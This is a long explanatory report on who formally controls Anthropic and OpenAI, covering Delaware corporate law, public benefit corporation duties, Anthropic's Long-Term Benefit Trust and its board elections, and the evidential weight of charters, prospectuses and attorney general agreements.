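# Who ultimately controls Anthropic and OpenAI: the evidence of charters, trusts and attorney general agreements

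## The documents that record who controls a company

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are American companies that build frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Ordinary investors do not choose most of the directors at either company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects.

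Control of a company like Anthropic or OpenAI can mean the power to dismiss the chief executive, refuse a merger, or stop the release of a dangerous model. Different people or bodies may hold these powers, and various legal documents set them out, only some of which are public. These documents cover only formal authority, so a cloud supplier that a company depends on may have considerable influence that appears in no charter.

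### How power runs in a Delaware corporation

Both companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's General Corporation Law supplies the rules wherever their own documents set no others. Section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, puts the board of directors in charge of managing the business or directing the people who do. The section allows exceptions in the certificate of incorporation, or charter, the document filed with the state that creates the corporation and sets its purpose, share classes and voting rights. A charter can give some of the board's powers to another person, who then takes on the matching duties.

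Stockholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive, according to the textbook chapter *Functions And Powers Of Directors*. Section 142(b) of the statute also allows officers to be chosen in other ways, if the board or the bylaws (the company's internal rulebook) provide for them. Stockholders do not run the company day to day. Some major transactions, usually mergers and charter amendments, need their consent as well as the board's approval, according to Delaware's own guide, *The Delaware Way*. Releasing a new product or AI model is ordinary business and needs no stockholder vote.

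Under sections 212 and 216 in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, each share carries one vote by default, and the candidates with the most votes win seats on the board. Anyone with more than half the votes therefore fills every seat up for election. A company's charter can change these defaults. Section 151(a), in the *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, lets a company issue classes of stock with full votes, limited votes or none. In an opinion from the Delaware Courts, a judge describes a common arrangement in which insiders hold a class of stock that carries votes but no economic ownership. Under section 141(d), a charter can also let one class elect particular directors and give some directors more votes than others. So a holder's percentage of the company may reveal very little about that holder's power, and a count of board seats can mislead unless one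 also checks how many votes each director casts.

Under section 141(k) of the Delaware Code, the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote for directors can generally remove any director, with or without cause. If the directors serve staggered terms, stockholders can remove them only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. If a class of stock elects its own directors, only that class can remove them without cause. As worded, this last protection does not cover removal for cause, so the stockholders as a whole can apparently still remove those directors for cause.

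Section 228 of the Delaware Code lets stockholders act by written consent, without a meeting. Holders with enough votes to pass a measure at a fully attended meeting can sign a consent and deliver it to the company. They don't have to give notice beforehand, but the company must promptly tell the stockholders who did not sign. A company's charter can prohibit this. If it doesn't, and the directors do not serve staggered terms, a majority holder can replace the whole board by written consent. Under the same conditions, a body that owns every share of a class that elects its own directors can replace those directors, since it is the only voter in that class.

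Unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, section 223 lets the remaining directors fill a vacant board seat, but if a class of shareholders has the right to elect the director for that seat, the other directors elected by that class choose the replacement.

A nonprofit has no stock, so it has no stockholders. In the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, section 114 substitutes "members" for stockholders for many purposes, including the rule on vacancies. Section 102 requires a corporation without stock to have members, but keeps its acts valid if it has none. If neither the charter nor the bylaws define membership, the law treats whoever is entitled to vote for the board as the members. Where only the directors can vote for directors, they are therefore the members, so the board picks its own successors and nobody outside it can vote it out.

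A self-electing nonprofit board can also amend its own charter. Section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, requires only a majority of all its directors, unless the charter also requires the members' approval. Amending the charter is generally harder in a company with stock. The board proposes the amendment, holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it, and any class whose special rights it would damage votes separately. This difference matters for OpenAI, which has a nonprofit at the top. The checks on such a board come mostly from courts and state attorneys general.

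### Appointing, consenting, halting

Marlow Valves, an invented company, has five directors with one vote each. Nora Quist owns all of its Class B stock, which lets her elect three of them. The other stockholders elect two. A pension fund that invested early has a contract under which Marlow may not sell itself without the fund's approval. A safety committee of directors can stop the shipment of any valve it thinks might burst.

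Quist has an appointment power, the right to elect or remove directors. It is the broadest of the powers at Marlow, but it is indirect. She cannot order the company to do anything, so she can get a new chief executive only if directors agree. Her three directors owe their duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, so they may well refuse a request from her. Her remedy is to replace them with people who might agree.

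The pension fund's consent right lets it block certain corporate actions, listed in advance, by withholding approval. The fund cannot force a sale, and it has no say over who runs Marlow or which valves the company sells. The right covers only the listed actions, so if the contract lists a "sale of the company", Marlow might still license all its patents to a competitor without asking. Delaware courts generally treat a corporate act that violates the charter as void, but the holder of a right that appears only in a contract may have to sue for breach. Since 2024, section 122(18) of the General Corporation Law has expressly allowed companies to promise stockholders by contract that they will not take certain actions without approval, so important consent rights can exist without appearing in the charter.

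The committee holds a halt power, which is the right to stop the release of a particular product or, at an AI company, a particular model or system. This power is narrow, but it is the only one of these powers that applies directly to the valve. Quist could get the same result only through the board, perhaps after changing its membership, and by then the valve may be in use. In practice, however, the committee can stop a shipment only if it learns of the problem before the shipment leaves.

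### What each document proves

The charter is the best evidence of who controls a company because it creates the voting rights. A press release that misstates who elects a director does not change who holds that right. Section 103 of the Delaware Code requires an authorized officer to sign any charter amendment, and the signature commonly serves as an affirmation, under penalties of perjury, that the document is the corporation's own act and that the facts in it are true. The state must keep a copy permanently as a public record. Under section 105, courts accept a certified copy as prima facie evidence of the facts that the law requires or permits it to state, meaning that they treat those facts as established unless someone proves otherwise.

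Anyone can order a Delaware company's charter from the state. The order form in the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Instructions for properly completing a Certification Memo* has a box for "All Charter Documents" and a choice between plain and certified copies. Customers send the form by post, or use an online upload service if they want to pay by card. Section 391, in the Delaware Code's *Miscellaneous Provisions* subchapter, sets the price of a plain copy at $10 for the first page and $2 for each additional page. A certified copy costs $50 plus $2 a page, and the Division's *Division of Corporations Fee Schedule*, revised on 1 August 2026, also lists the $50 charge. A forty-page charter therefore costs $88 plain or $130 certified. An outside researcher obtained Anthropic's charter from the state in 2024.

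It helps to check which documents are on file before ordering a company's charter, because the charter legally includes every later filing that amends it. An old copy can therefore be accurate but out of date. Delaware's website shows a company's current filing history for $20, and the state issues a certificate listing every document on file, with its date and time, for $175, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Accessing Corporate Information*.

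A charter does not record everything that determines who controls a company. The filing does not include bylaws. Stockholders can also agree on how to vote, and section 218 of the Delaware Code requires only that the agreement be in writing and signed. A charter can make a class's votes depend on an outside event, but the text does not show whether that event has happened. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found gaps of this kind in the charter that Anthropic had amended that September. The charter takes its definition of "Founders" from a voting agreement that Anthropic has not published. The trust agreement behind the Long-Term Benefit Trust and an agreement on investors' rights were not public either, so loops could only guess at the powers in them.

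Some of these documents are open only to stockholders. Under section 220, a stockholder with a proper purpose can inspect the bylaws, board minutes and any agreement that the charter incorporates by reference. The company may require confidentiality as a condition, so an investor's lawyers could know who controls the company even if the public never finds out.

A prospectus, the document through which a company offers its shares to the public, is comparable to the charter as evidence of who controls the company. Companies file it with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, which publishes it online for free. Companies face heavier liability for a prospectus than for almost anything else they write. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the registration statement, which includes the prospectus,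 without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters are also liable unless they can show that they took reasonable care. A prospectus often summarizes agreements that a charter only mentions, and the company may attach the full text as an exhibit. Without the exhibit, the reader has only a lawyer's summary, which may omit an important exception.

The next kind of document is a signed agreement with a public official. The main one here is the memorandum of understanding of 27 October 2025 between OpenAI's nonprofit and California's attorney general. An attorney general's office may publish such an agreement, or it may be available through a public-records request. The agreement binds the company, and the official can go to court over a breach to the extent that the terms and the underlying law allow. The official may also have grounds to reopen the matter if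 the company lied to get the agreement. These powers are a serious deterrent, but they work only if the official chooses to act. Such agreements tend to record a company's promises about how it will govern itself, but not the bylaws and resolutions that carry out those promises.

Company announcements are easy to find and easy to change, so the date of the copy matters. Investors who sue over a false announcement under the main federal antifraud rule must show that the company knew it was false or was reckless about it, which makes the case harder to win than one over a false prospectus. Most announcements are probably true, but they leave out voting thresholds and exceptions, and sometimes the fact the reader needs. When Anthropic announced that Chris Liddell had joined its board, it did not state who had appointed him, and loops had to work out by elimination that it was the Trust.

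Press reports of unpublished documents rank last as evidence. The reporter may have seen the actual contract, and for some powers these reports are the best evidence available. But readers cannot check the wording, and the outcome can depend on whether a clause requires a majority of all shares or a majority of each class. The publisher is accountable for its reporting, but no company officer has signed a statement that it is accurate.

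### Four questions for any power

To judge a power at Anthropic or OpenAI, readers need to know who holds it, by what vote, who can undo it, and which document establishes it. The answers for Marlow Valves follow, assuming the committee exists only because the board passed a resolution to create it.

| Power | Holder and vote | Who can undo it | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elect three of five directors | Quist alone, as the only Class B holder | The board and stockholders by charter amendment, but only if Quist agrees in a separate class vote | Charter |
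| Block a sale of the company | The pension fund, by withholding approval | The fund and Marlow together, by changing the contract | Unpublished contract |
| Stop a valve | The safety committee, by a majority of members present | A majority of the board, by a new resolution | Board resolution |

The third column shows the committee's weakness. Section 141(c) of the Delaware Code lets a board delegate most of its authority to a committee, but the board can ordinarily revoke by resolution any authority it delegated that way. Quist's three directors could therefore abolish the committee the same day it stopped a valve.

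Marlow could guard against that with a charter clause that requires four of the five directors to approve abolishing or overruling the committee. Quist would then need at least one of the two directors she does not elect. Under Section 242 of the Delaware Code, a charter provision that requires a larger vote can be repealed only by that larger vote. The clause would also have to cover the committee's membership, or her three directors could appoint themselves to it.

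## What public benefit corporation status requires and permits

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. The rules for it are in sections 361 to 368 of the General Corporation Law, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. Under section 361, a PBC follows the same law as any other Delaware corporation, except where these sections impose additional or different requirements. The ordinary rules for electing and removing directors and amending charters therefore apply to Anthropic and OpenAI Group, except where their charters change them.

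### The duty to balance

Section 362 requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit that the company will promote. The statute defines a public benefit loosely, as any positive effect, or reduction in a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Its examples include artistic, religious, medical and technological effects, so most lawful businesses could write a qualifying clause. The eyewear maker Warby Parker, one of the few publicly traded PBCs, names access to products that promote vision and eye health, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026).

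Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in the charter. The statute does not define "balances" or rank or weight these interests. PBC directors can pursue the public benefit for its own sake. At an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors may help employees or the public only so far as this also serves the stockholders financially, according to a note by the law firm Gibson Dunn, *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026).

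### The protection for directors

The duty to balance competing interests is vague enough that directors could be sued whichever way they decided, so section 365(b) protects them. When a decision involves that balance, a director has met all fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

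The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, first ruled on how this works on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In January 2025 MPower risked falling below the $17 million in cash that its debt agreements required. Two of its lenders, who already held about a quarter of the common stock, offered new financing. In return they wanted the option to convert about $109 million of debt into stock. The conversion price ended up at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's 2021 funding round, and full conversion would give the lenders about 85% of the company. A committee of three independent directors looked for better offers, then approved the deal. Holders of more than half the stock had objected and demanded a vote, but the company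 never held one. Holders of about 30% of the stock sued.

Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case. Under the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 case, directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. Cook held that this cannot be the sole aim of PBC directors, because the statute requires them to balance other interests against it. He then applied section 365(b) and required the stockholders to plead facts suggesting that the directors did not qualify for its protection. The stockholders conceded that the committee was disinterested. They challenged how well informed it was only about the search for rival financing, which bears on stockholders' financial interests and not on the other two interests that directors must balance. Cook read the "ordinary, sound judgment" condition as a ban on corporate waste, meaning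 giving something away for nothing, and MPower had received money it urgently needed.

Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that PBC boards should now have significant protection and flexibility. (Simmerman helped design Anthropic's Trust as outside counsel.) Their conclusion is probably right, but the ruling supports it less strongly than it may seem to. Cook decided on the complaint alone, before hearing any evidence, and the stockholders had conceded a lot. Gibson Dunn points out that they had not used their right to inspect the company's records before suing. Cook also left open whether a court should test the reasonableness of a PBC board's balancing when the board sells control of the company, and a higher court may disagree with him.

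Section 365(c) further protects directors. Delaware lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance counts as neither, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create such a conflict unless it would at an ordinary corporation. A director with a large stake in an AI developer can therefore generally vote to release a lucrative model and still count as disinterested.

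### The report to stockholders

Under section 366, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board therefore both sets the standards and judges whether the company met them. The law requires no independent audit, CNA notes, though some PBCs seek certification from the nonprofit B Lab.

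The statute also does not require the company to publish the statement. A charter or bylaws can require publication, more frequent statements or the use of an outside standard. The attorneys general of Delaware and California made OpenAI agree to report publicly, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), whose writers include a former OpenAI employee and several critics of the restructuring. Anthropic would find it hard to keep its statement private now that anyone can buy its stock.

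### Who can sue, and how much stock it takes

Both companies name humanity as the beneficiary of their work, but members of the public cannot sue to enforce that purpose. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Section 367 allows only stockholders with a minimum holding to sue over the directors' duty to balance interests. Someone injured by an AI model may have an ordinary claim, such as negligence, but cannot sue the directors for neglecting humanity. Attorneys general supervise charities, so they have some authority over OpenAI's nonprofit, but PBC status alone does not bring a company under that supervision.

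If the company has shares listed on a national stock exchange, the plaintiffs must hold at least 2% of the outstanding shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. If it does not, they must hold the full 2%, which is worth far more than $2 million at companies of this size.

Anthropic offered its shares to the public at $83. At that price, plaintiffs need 24,097 shares to reach $2 million. They can pool their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each would qualify. The 2% alternative would be far higher, at $30 billion, based on the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion reported by KSL, a Utah news outlet. The law values the holding on the day the plaintiffs sue, so the number of shares they need changes with the market price. At $166 a share, they would need about 12,050.

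OpenAI Group has no listed shares, so investors need a 2% holding to sue. At the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that holding is worth about $17 billion if every share has the same value. Very few investors can reach this threshold alone, but the OpenAI Foundation can, since it held about 26% of the company after the October 2025 restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain. A stock market listing would lower OpenAI Group's threshold to $2 million as well.

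A safety campaigner with $2 million could meet only some of the conditions for suing Anthropic by buying stock, because section 367 leaves in place the other conditions for derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf. Section 327 generally requires the plaintiff to have owned stock when the disputed decision took place, so the campaigner would have to buy before the decision, and would then still have to overcome the protection in section 365(b). Anthropic's Trust seems to be worse placed than the campaigner, because its Class T stock is a single share that it cannot sell. That share alone apparently would not meet the threshold, so the Trust's remedy is to replace directors.

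These limits are tighter than those at an ordinary corporation, where Delaware sets no minimum holding for derivative suits, according to an online casebook on H2O. They are also tighter than before, because section 367 once covered only derivative suits (Delaware Code, *Derivative suits*, 2019) and now covers any action to enforce the balance.

### The two purpose clauses

Anthropic's amended charter of 7 May 2026 commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". OpenAI Group's charter of 28 October 2025 sets it the goal to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and names "conducting and/or funding" AI research as one way of pursuing it. CNA quotes both clauses.

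| Element | Anthropic | OpenAI Group |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "develop and maintain" | "ensure" |
| Manner | "responsibly" | None stated |
| Technology | "advanced AI" | "artificial general intelligence" |
| Beneficiary | "humanity" | "all of humanity" |
| Time | "long term" | None stated |
| Means | The development itself | "conducting and/or funding" AI research |

Anthropic's clause describes an activity, while OpenAI Group's describes an outcome. The difference would matter if either company considered giving up frontier development. OpenAI Group could plausibly claim to be serving its mission by paying for other people's research. Not For Private Gain even argues that the mission might require OpenAI not to compete in some circumstances. Anthropic would have more difficulty reconciling a complete stop with "develop and maintain", although the word "responsibly" would help its case.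 However, because no single company can "ensure" an outcome for everyone on Earth, it is difficult to prove that OpenAI Group has failed to promote one.

"Advanced AI" in Anthropic's clause clearly covers the models the company sells today. Artificial general intelligence usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work, so OpenAI Group's directors could argue about whether a particular product falls under the main part of their clause. The word "all" in OpenAI's clause gives some support to spreading the benefits widely, which Anthropic's clause leaves open to interpretation.

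Neither clause contains the word "safety", though "responsibly" comes close. The phrase "long term" in Anthropic's clause gives directors a textual reason to accept losses now. Morley, Berger and Simmerman write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders think the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A director who shares that belief could cite the clause to justify either delaying a model or releasing it sooner.

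A company can also change its purpose clause. In its original 2021 charter, Anthropic promised "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", but it replaced that phrase with the current one in later charters. The software developer Willison (2026) found the original wording in copies of the charters that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware and shared online.

### Adding and dropping the status

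Before 2020, a Delaware company needed a two-thirds stockholder vote to become a PBC or stop being one. When an ordinary corporation converted into a PBC, its stockholders could also demand that the company pay them a fair price for their shares, a right known as appraisal. The 2020 amendments removed both rules, according to Gibson Dunn. Either change now follows the ordinary procedure for charter amendments, which requires a majority of all votes unless the company's charter requires more.

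Section 363, which used to contain the supermajority rule, now only bars mergers between PBCs and nonprofit corporations without stock. The OpenAI Foundation therefore cannot merge with OpenAI Group while OpenAI Group remains a PBC.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, shows how easily a company can give up the status. It organized in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the form, with the stated purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported this purpose and said that Nevada law called for a yearly assessment and a public report. xAI dropped the status in May 2024, while Musk was in litigation with OpenAI. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relayed the news from CNBC, which relied on filings with Nevada's secretary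 of state that anyone could check.

xAI was a Nevada company when it gave up its benefit corporation status, so Delaware's 2020 amendments did not apply, and Nevada's rule is stricter than Delaware's. Under Nevada Revised Statutes' *Termination of status as benefit corporation* (2019), a company ends the status by amending its articles with a "minimum status vote". The current Nevada Revised Statutes define that as at least two-thirds of the votes of each class, including classes that normally have limited voting rights or none. If xAI followed the statute, it obtained this vote without attracting public attention. A supermajority requirement protects a public purpose only if enough stockholders want to keep it, and in a private company a small group may hold enough stock to decide the vote.

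### Whether the status puts safety first

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a PBC, unlike a conventional corporation, "is required to advance its stated mission". Under section 365 of the statute, directors must weigh that mission against other interests, but they do not have to give it priority. The section therefore does not require Anthropic or OpenAI Group to put safety ahead of profit.

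Suppose a developer has finished a model that testers think might help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Fixing the problem would take six months and cost $3 billion in lost sales. The directors read the test results, none of them has a conflict of interest, and they vote to delay the release. PBC status gives them good protection if stockholders sue. They can openly say that they accepted the loss for the public's sake and never expect to recover it. At an ordinary corporation, they would be wise to explain the delay as a way to avoid lawsuits or protect the brand.

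Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. An investor who buys after reading that has a weak basis for complaint. But courts already defer to ordinary boards on most business decisions, so a six-month delay would often survive a legal challenge at a conventional company too.

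The protection probably makes the most difference when someone offers to buy the company. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. *Drakes Landing* supports the view that PBC directors have more freedom. In the law firm Wachtell Lipton's (2026) summary of the ruling, they "can and must balance" the interests in the statute. An AI developer's board could apparently turn down the highest bidder because it expected that bidder to be reckless.

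Now suppose the directors in the pathogen example instead vote to release the model at once, with a filter they believe will catch most dangerous requests. They have read the same test results and reason that the model will also speed up medical research and that a less careful competitor is about to release something similar. Section 365(b) protects this decision on the same terms as the delay. A stockholder challenging it would have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person would have agreed with them.

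The people who built these companies' structures seem to have understood that PBC status alone does not require directors to put the mission first. Morley and colleagues, who served as Anthropic's outside counsel, write that the PBC form "allows" the board to pursue the mission along with profit, and describe it as a first step that Anthropic supplemented with the Trust. In a letter about OpenAI's restructuring plans, Not For Private Gain objected that a PBC's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the charter gave them one. The charter that OpenAI Group later filed requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, a provision that would have been unnecessary if PBC status already had that effect.

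The status does impose some discipline on the board. In *Drakes Landing*, Cook suggested that PBC directors must inform themselves about all the interests they balance, including the public benefit. A board that never looked at a model's risks might therefore lose its protection, and Gibson Dunn advises boards to record how they weighed each interest. Directors have a reason to ask about safety before they decide, but they remain free to decide either way. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that "the real test" will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

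### No seat on the board

If Marlow Valves became a PBC, Nora Quist would still elect three of its five directors. The board would have a new balancing duty, but nobody would gain or lose the power to choose its members. None of the eight sections of the PBC statute creates a seat for the public, the employees or a safety expert, and none lets an outsider nominate or remove a director.

Anyone who wants a PBC's board to favor its mission must therefore arrange this separately, usually through the company's stock, as Anthropic did with the Trust's Class T stock and OpenAI did with a special class for its Foundation. According to KSL, Anthropic's prospectus covers the possibility that the Class T stock will cease to exist. If that happened and the charter gave the Trust's seats to nobody else, the remaining voting stockholders would elect the whole board, and the directors would still have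 the same duty to balance.

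## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors

Public benefit corporation status lets directors weigh the public interest, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic gave this limit as its reason for creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in 2023. The Trust holds a single share of Class T stock, which lets it elect four of the company's seven directors.

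### A trust without beneficiaries

The trust began in 2021 as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which Anthropic wrote into the documents for its Series A funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so in the meantime the company worked with outside lawyers and law professors to find weaknesses in the design. It turned the committee into a trust, and in 2023, at the close of its Series C round, it amended its charter to create the Class T stock.

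The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", a form that Delaware law allows, in which the trustees serve a stated purpose, here the same as Anthropic's own, rather than particular beneficiaries. In most trusts, beneficiaries can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Because this Trust has no beneficiaries to do so, Morley and colleagues explain, the trust agreement lets the company enforce its terms, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. This gives enforcement rights to the company the trustees oversee and to the investors whose influence they are supposed to balance.

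The Class T share lets the trustees elect and remove directors. It also entitles them to advance notice of certain major actions. In the charter that applied before Anthropic's stock market listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, according to loops. The notice gives the trustees time to raise the matter with the directors they elected, but it is not a veto. The share carries no vote on other stockholder matters and no right to dividends or sale proceeds. (The Trust used to own 1,000 Class T shares, which Anthropic combined into one in September 2026.)

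Anthropic phased in the Trust's power to elect directors. The trustees could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as dates passed or the company reached fundraising targets. They would elect a majority within four years regardless of fundraising. Anthropic said the gradual approach would let it correct an experimental design, and that a young company often works best with few people to consult.

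### How trustees get and keep their seats

The Trust has places for five voting trustees. Anthropic's board chose the original five after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen new trustees themselves since then. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, and consider their views, before appointing anyone. Morley and colleagues describe this as a duty to consult, so the company apparently cannot veto a candidate.

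Trustees serve one-year terms, so each needs the others' support every year to stay. This makes it easy to replace a trustee who neglects the job, but it also lets trustees who tire of a lone dissenter replace that person when the term ends.

Anthropic says new trustees have no financial stake in the company. They also cannot profit from the Class T share, which has no economic rights. Company directors, by contrast, often receive part of their pay in stock, so a decision that hurts the share price costs them money.

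Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's case shows a limit to this separation. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026. He left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But a trustee can evidently go straight from overseeing Anthropic to working for it, and a trustee who hoped to do so would have a reason to stay on good terms with management, even without owning shares in the company.

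Trustees depend on Anthropic for much of what they know about it. Under an agreement with the company, they can request any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse a request if, for example, it would expose customers' confidential information or clearly cost far more than it was worth.

### Who the trustees are

The five original trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust; Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under human control; and Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US.

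Matheny left in December 2023, and Christiano left in April 2024 for a job in the US government. Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security, joined in June 2025. Cuéllar joined in January 2026 as Bahl and Robinson departed, leaving three trustees. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and Cuéllar left the next month. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined on 21 October.

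After Stubbs's appointment, the trustees were Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, with one place vacant. *Anthropic goes public*, a blog post from 26 November (Vonk, 2026), gives the number as five but names no trustees. Vonk was probably repeating the number the design calls for. Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO*, which drew on the revised prospectus, says more carefully that the Trust "is intended to have" five.

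Nine people have served as trustees in about three years, and only Shah has served throughout. The trust agreement presumably sets the vote needed to elect a director. If it requires a simple majority, the empty trustee seat could also affect elections, because four trustees can split two against two and leave a board seat empty.

### The directors the Trust has elected

According to a 2024 press report, the Trust elected one of five directors at the time and would elect two from July of that year and three from November. The report is quoted in the discussion of a LessWrong post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The table compares these phase-in dates with the months in which directors joined.

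| Director | Joined | Trust's right to the seat began | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | By May 2024 | Unclear |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | July 2024 | 10 months |
| Chris Liddell, former Microsoft finance chief and White House official | February 2026 | November 2024 | 15 months |
| Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

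The first seat may also have been filled late, because the 2021 plan set the first election for 2023. The table matches directors to seats in the order they joined the board, which is the simplest reading.

Under the November 2024 step, the Trust was to elect three of five directors. But two founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and an investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi, already held three of the seats, so either one of them had to leave or the board had to grow. The board grew to seven seats, and the Trust's share rose to four.

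Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the Trust had appointed Narasimhan. He joined Kreps, Hastings and Liddell on the board, giving the Trust four of seven directors and its first actual majority. This came about seventeen months after the date in the press report, but within the four-year limit Anthropic had set. Kreps resigned in May, and loops attributes his resignation to a probable conflict of interest. The Trust had filled all four of its seats for less than seven weeks. As of 7 October, it had not replaced him.

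Nothing in the public record suggests that Anthropic blocked these appointments. The trustees may have had trouble finding people who were qualified, willing and free of conflicts, and Anthropic itself took a year to find the first trustees. For most of the period after November 2024, the Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board but had elected fewer directors than that.

### Three directors against three

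According to loops, under the charter in force before the listing, common stockholders elected two directors, the Amodeis, and holders of voting preferred stock elected Razavi. The Trust's directors were Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. Its fourth seat was empty, so it had elected three of the six sitting directors instead of four of seven, which would have been a majority. If the board tied, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, cast the deciding vote, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

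Suppose the board had voted that summer on whether to delay a model by three months, with Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan in favor and the Amodeis and Razavi opposed. Dario Amodei would have broken the three-to-three tie, and the release would have gone ahead. If the Trust had filled its fourth seat with someone who shared the other three's concerns, the delay would have passed four to three.

The result changes only slightly if the motion is to dismiss Dario Amodei. He presumably could not break the tie, because he would have an obvious conflict of interest. But a motion needs a majority to pass, and three votes out of six are not a majority, so he would keep his job.

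If one of four Trust directors was absent, the directors whom the Trust did not elect could also have prevented a vote by staying away. Unless a company's bylaws set a different quorum, Delaware law allows its board to act only at a meeting attended by a majority of the total number of directors. If that number includes empty seats, Anthropic's quorum was four. Four Trust directors could meet it alone, but three would have needed another director to attend.

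The directors might not vote according to who elected them. Hastings might side with the Amodeis, or Razavi with the Trust's directors, and the trustees cannot tell any director how to vote. The Trust could have ended the problem at any time by electing a fourth director, which makes the five-month vacancy more puzzling. In a footnote, loops urges the trustees to "get on filling that vacant seat".

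NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, even with all its seats filled. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus also gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks and its effects on society, but the leaders can ignore the advice.

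### The board after the listing

The securities regulator cleared Anthropic's offering on 18 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), and trading began the next day. The Trust kept its four board seats. In 2023 Anthropic had created another seat for its Series C and later investors, to give them direct representation "into the future". Under the new structure, stockholders as a whole elect the other three directors, and the founders' Class F share holds 50.1% of that vote, so investors no longer have a director of their own choosing.

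It is less clear whether the vacancy was filled. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October, describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board. Authorized seats include empty ones, so the statement would be true whether the Trust had three directors in office or four. A Reuters story about the filing, The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, mentions Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan but no fourth Trust director. This suggests the seat was still empty in late October, though the story is not presented as a full list of the board.

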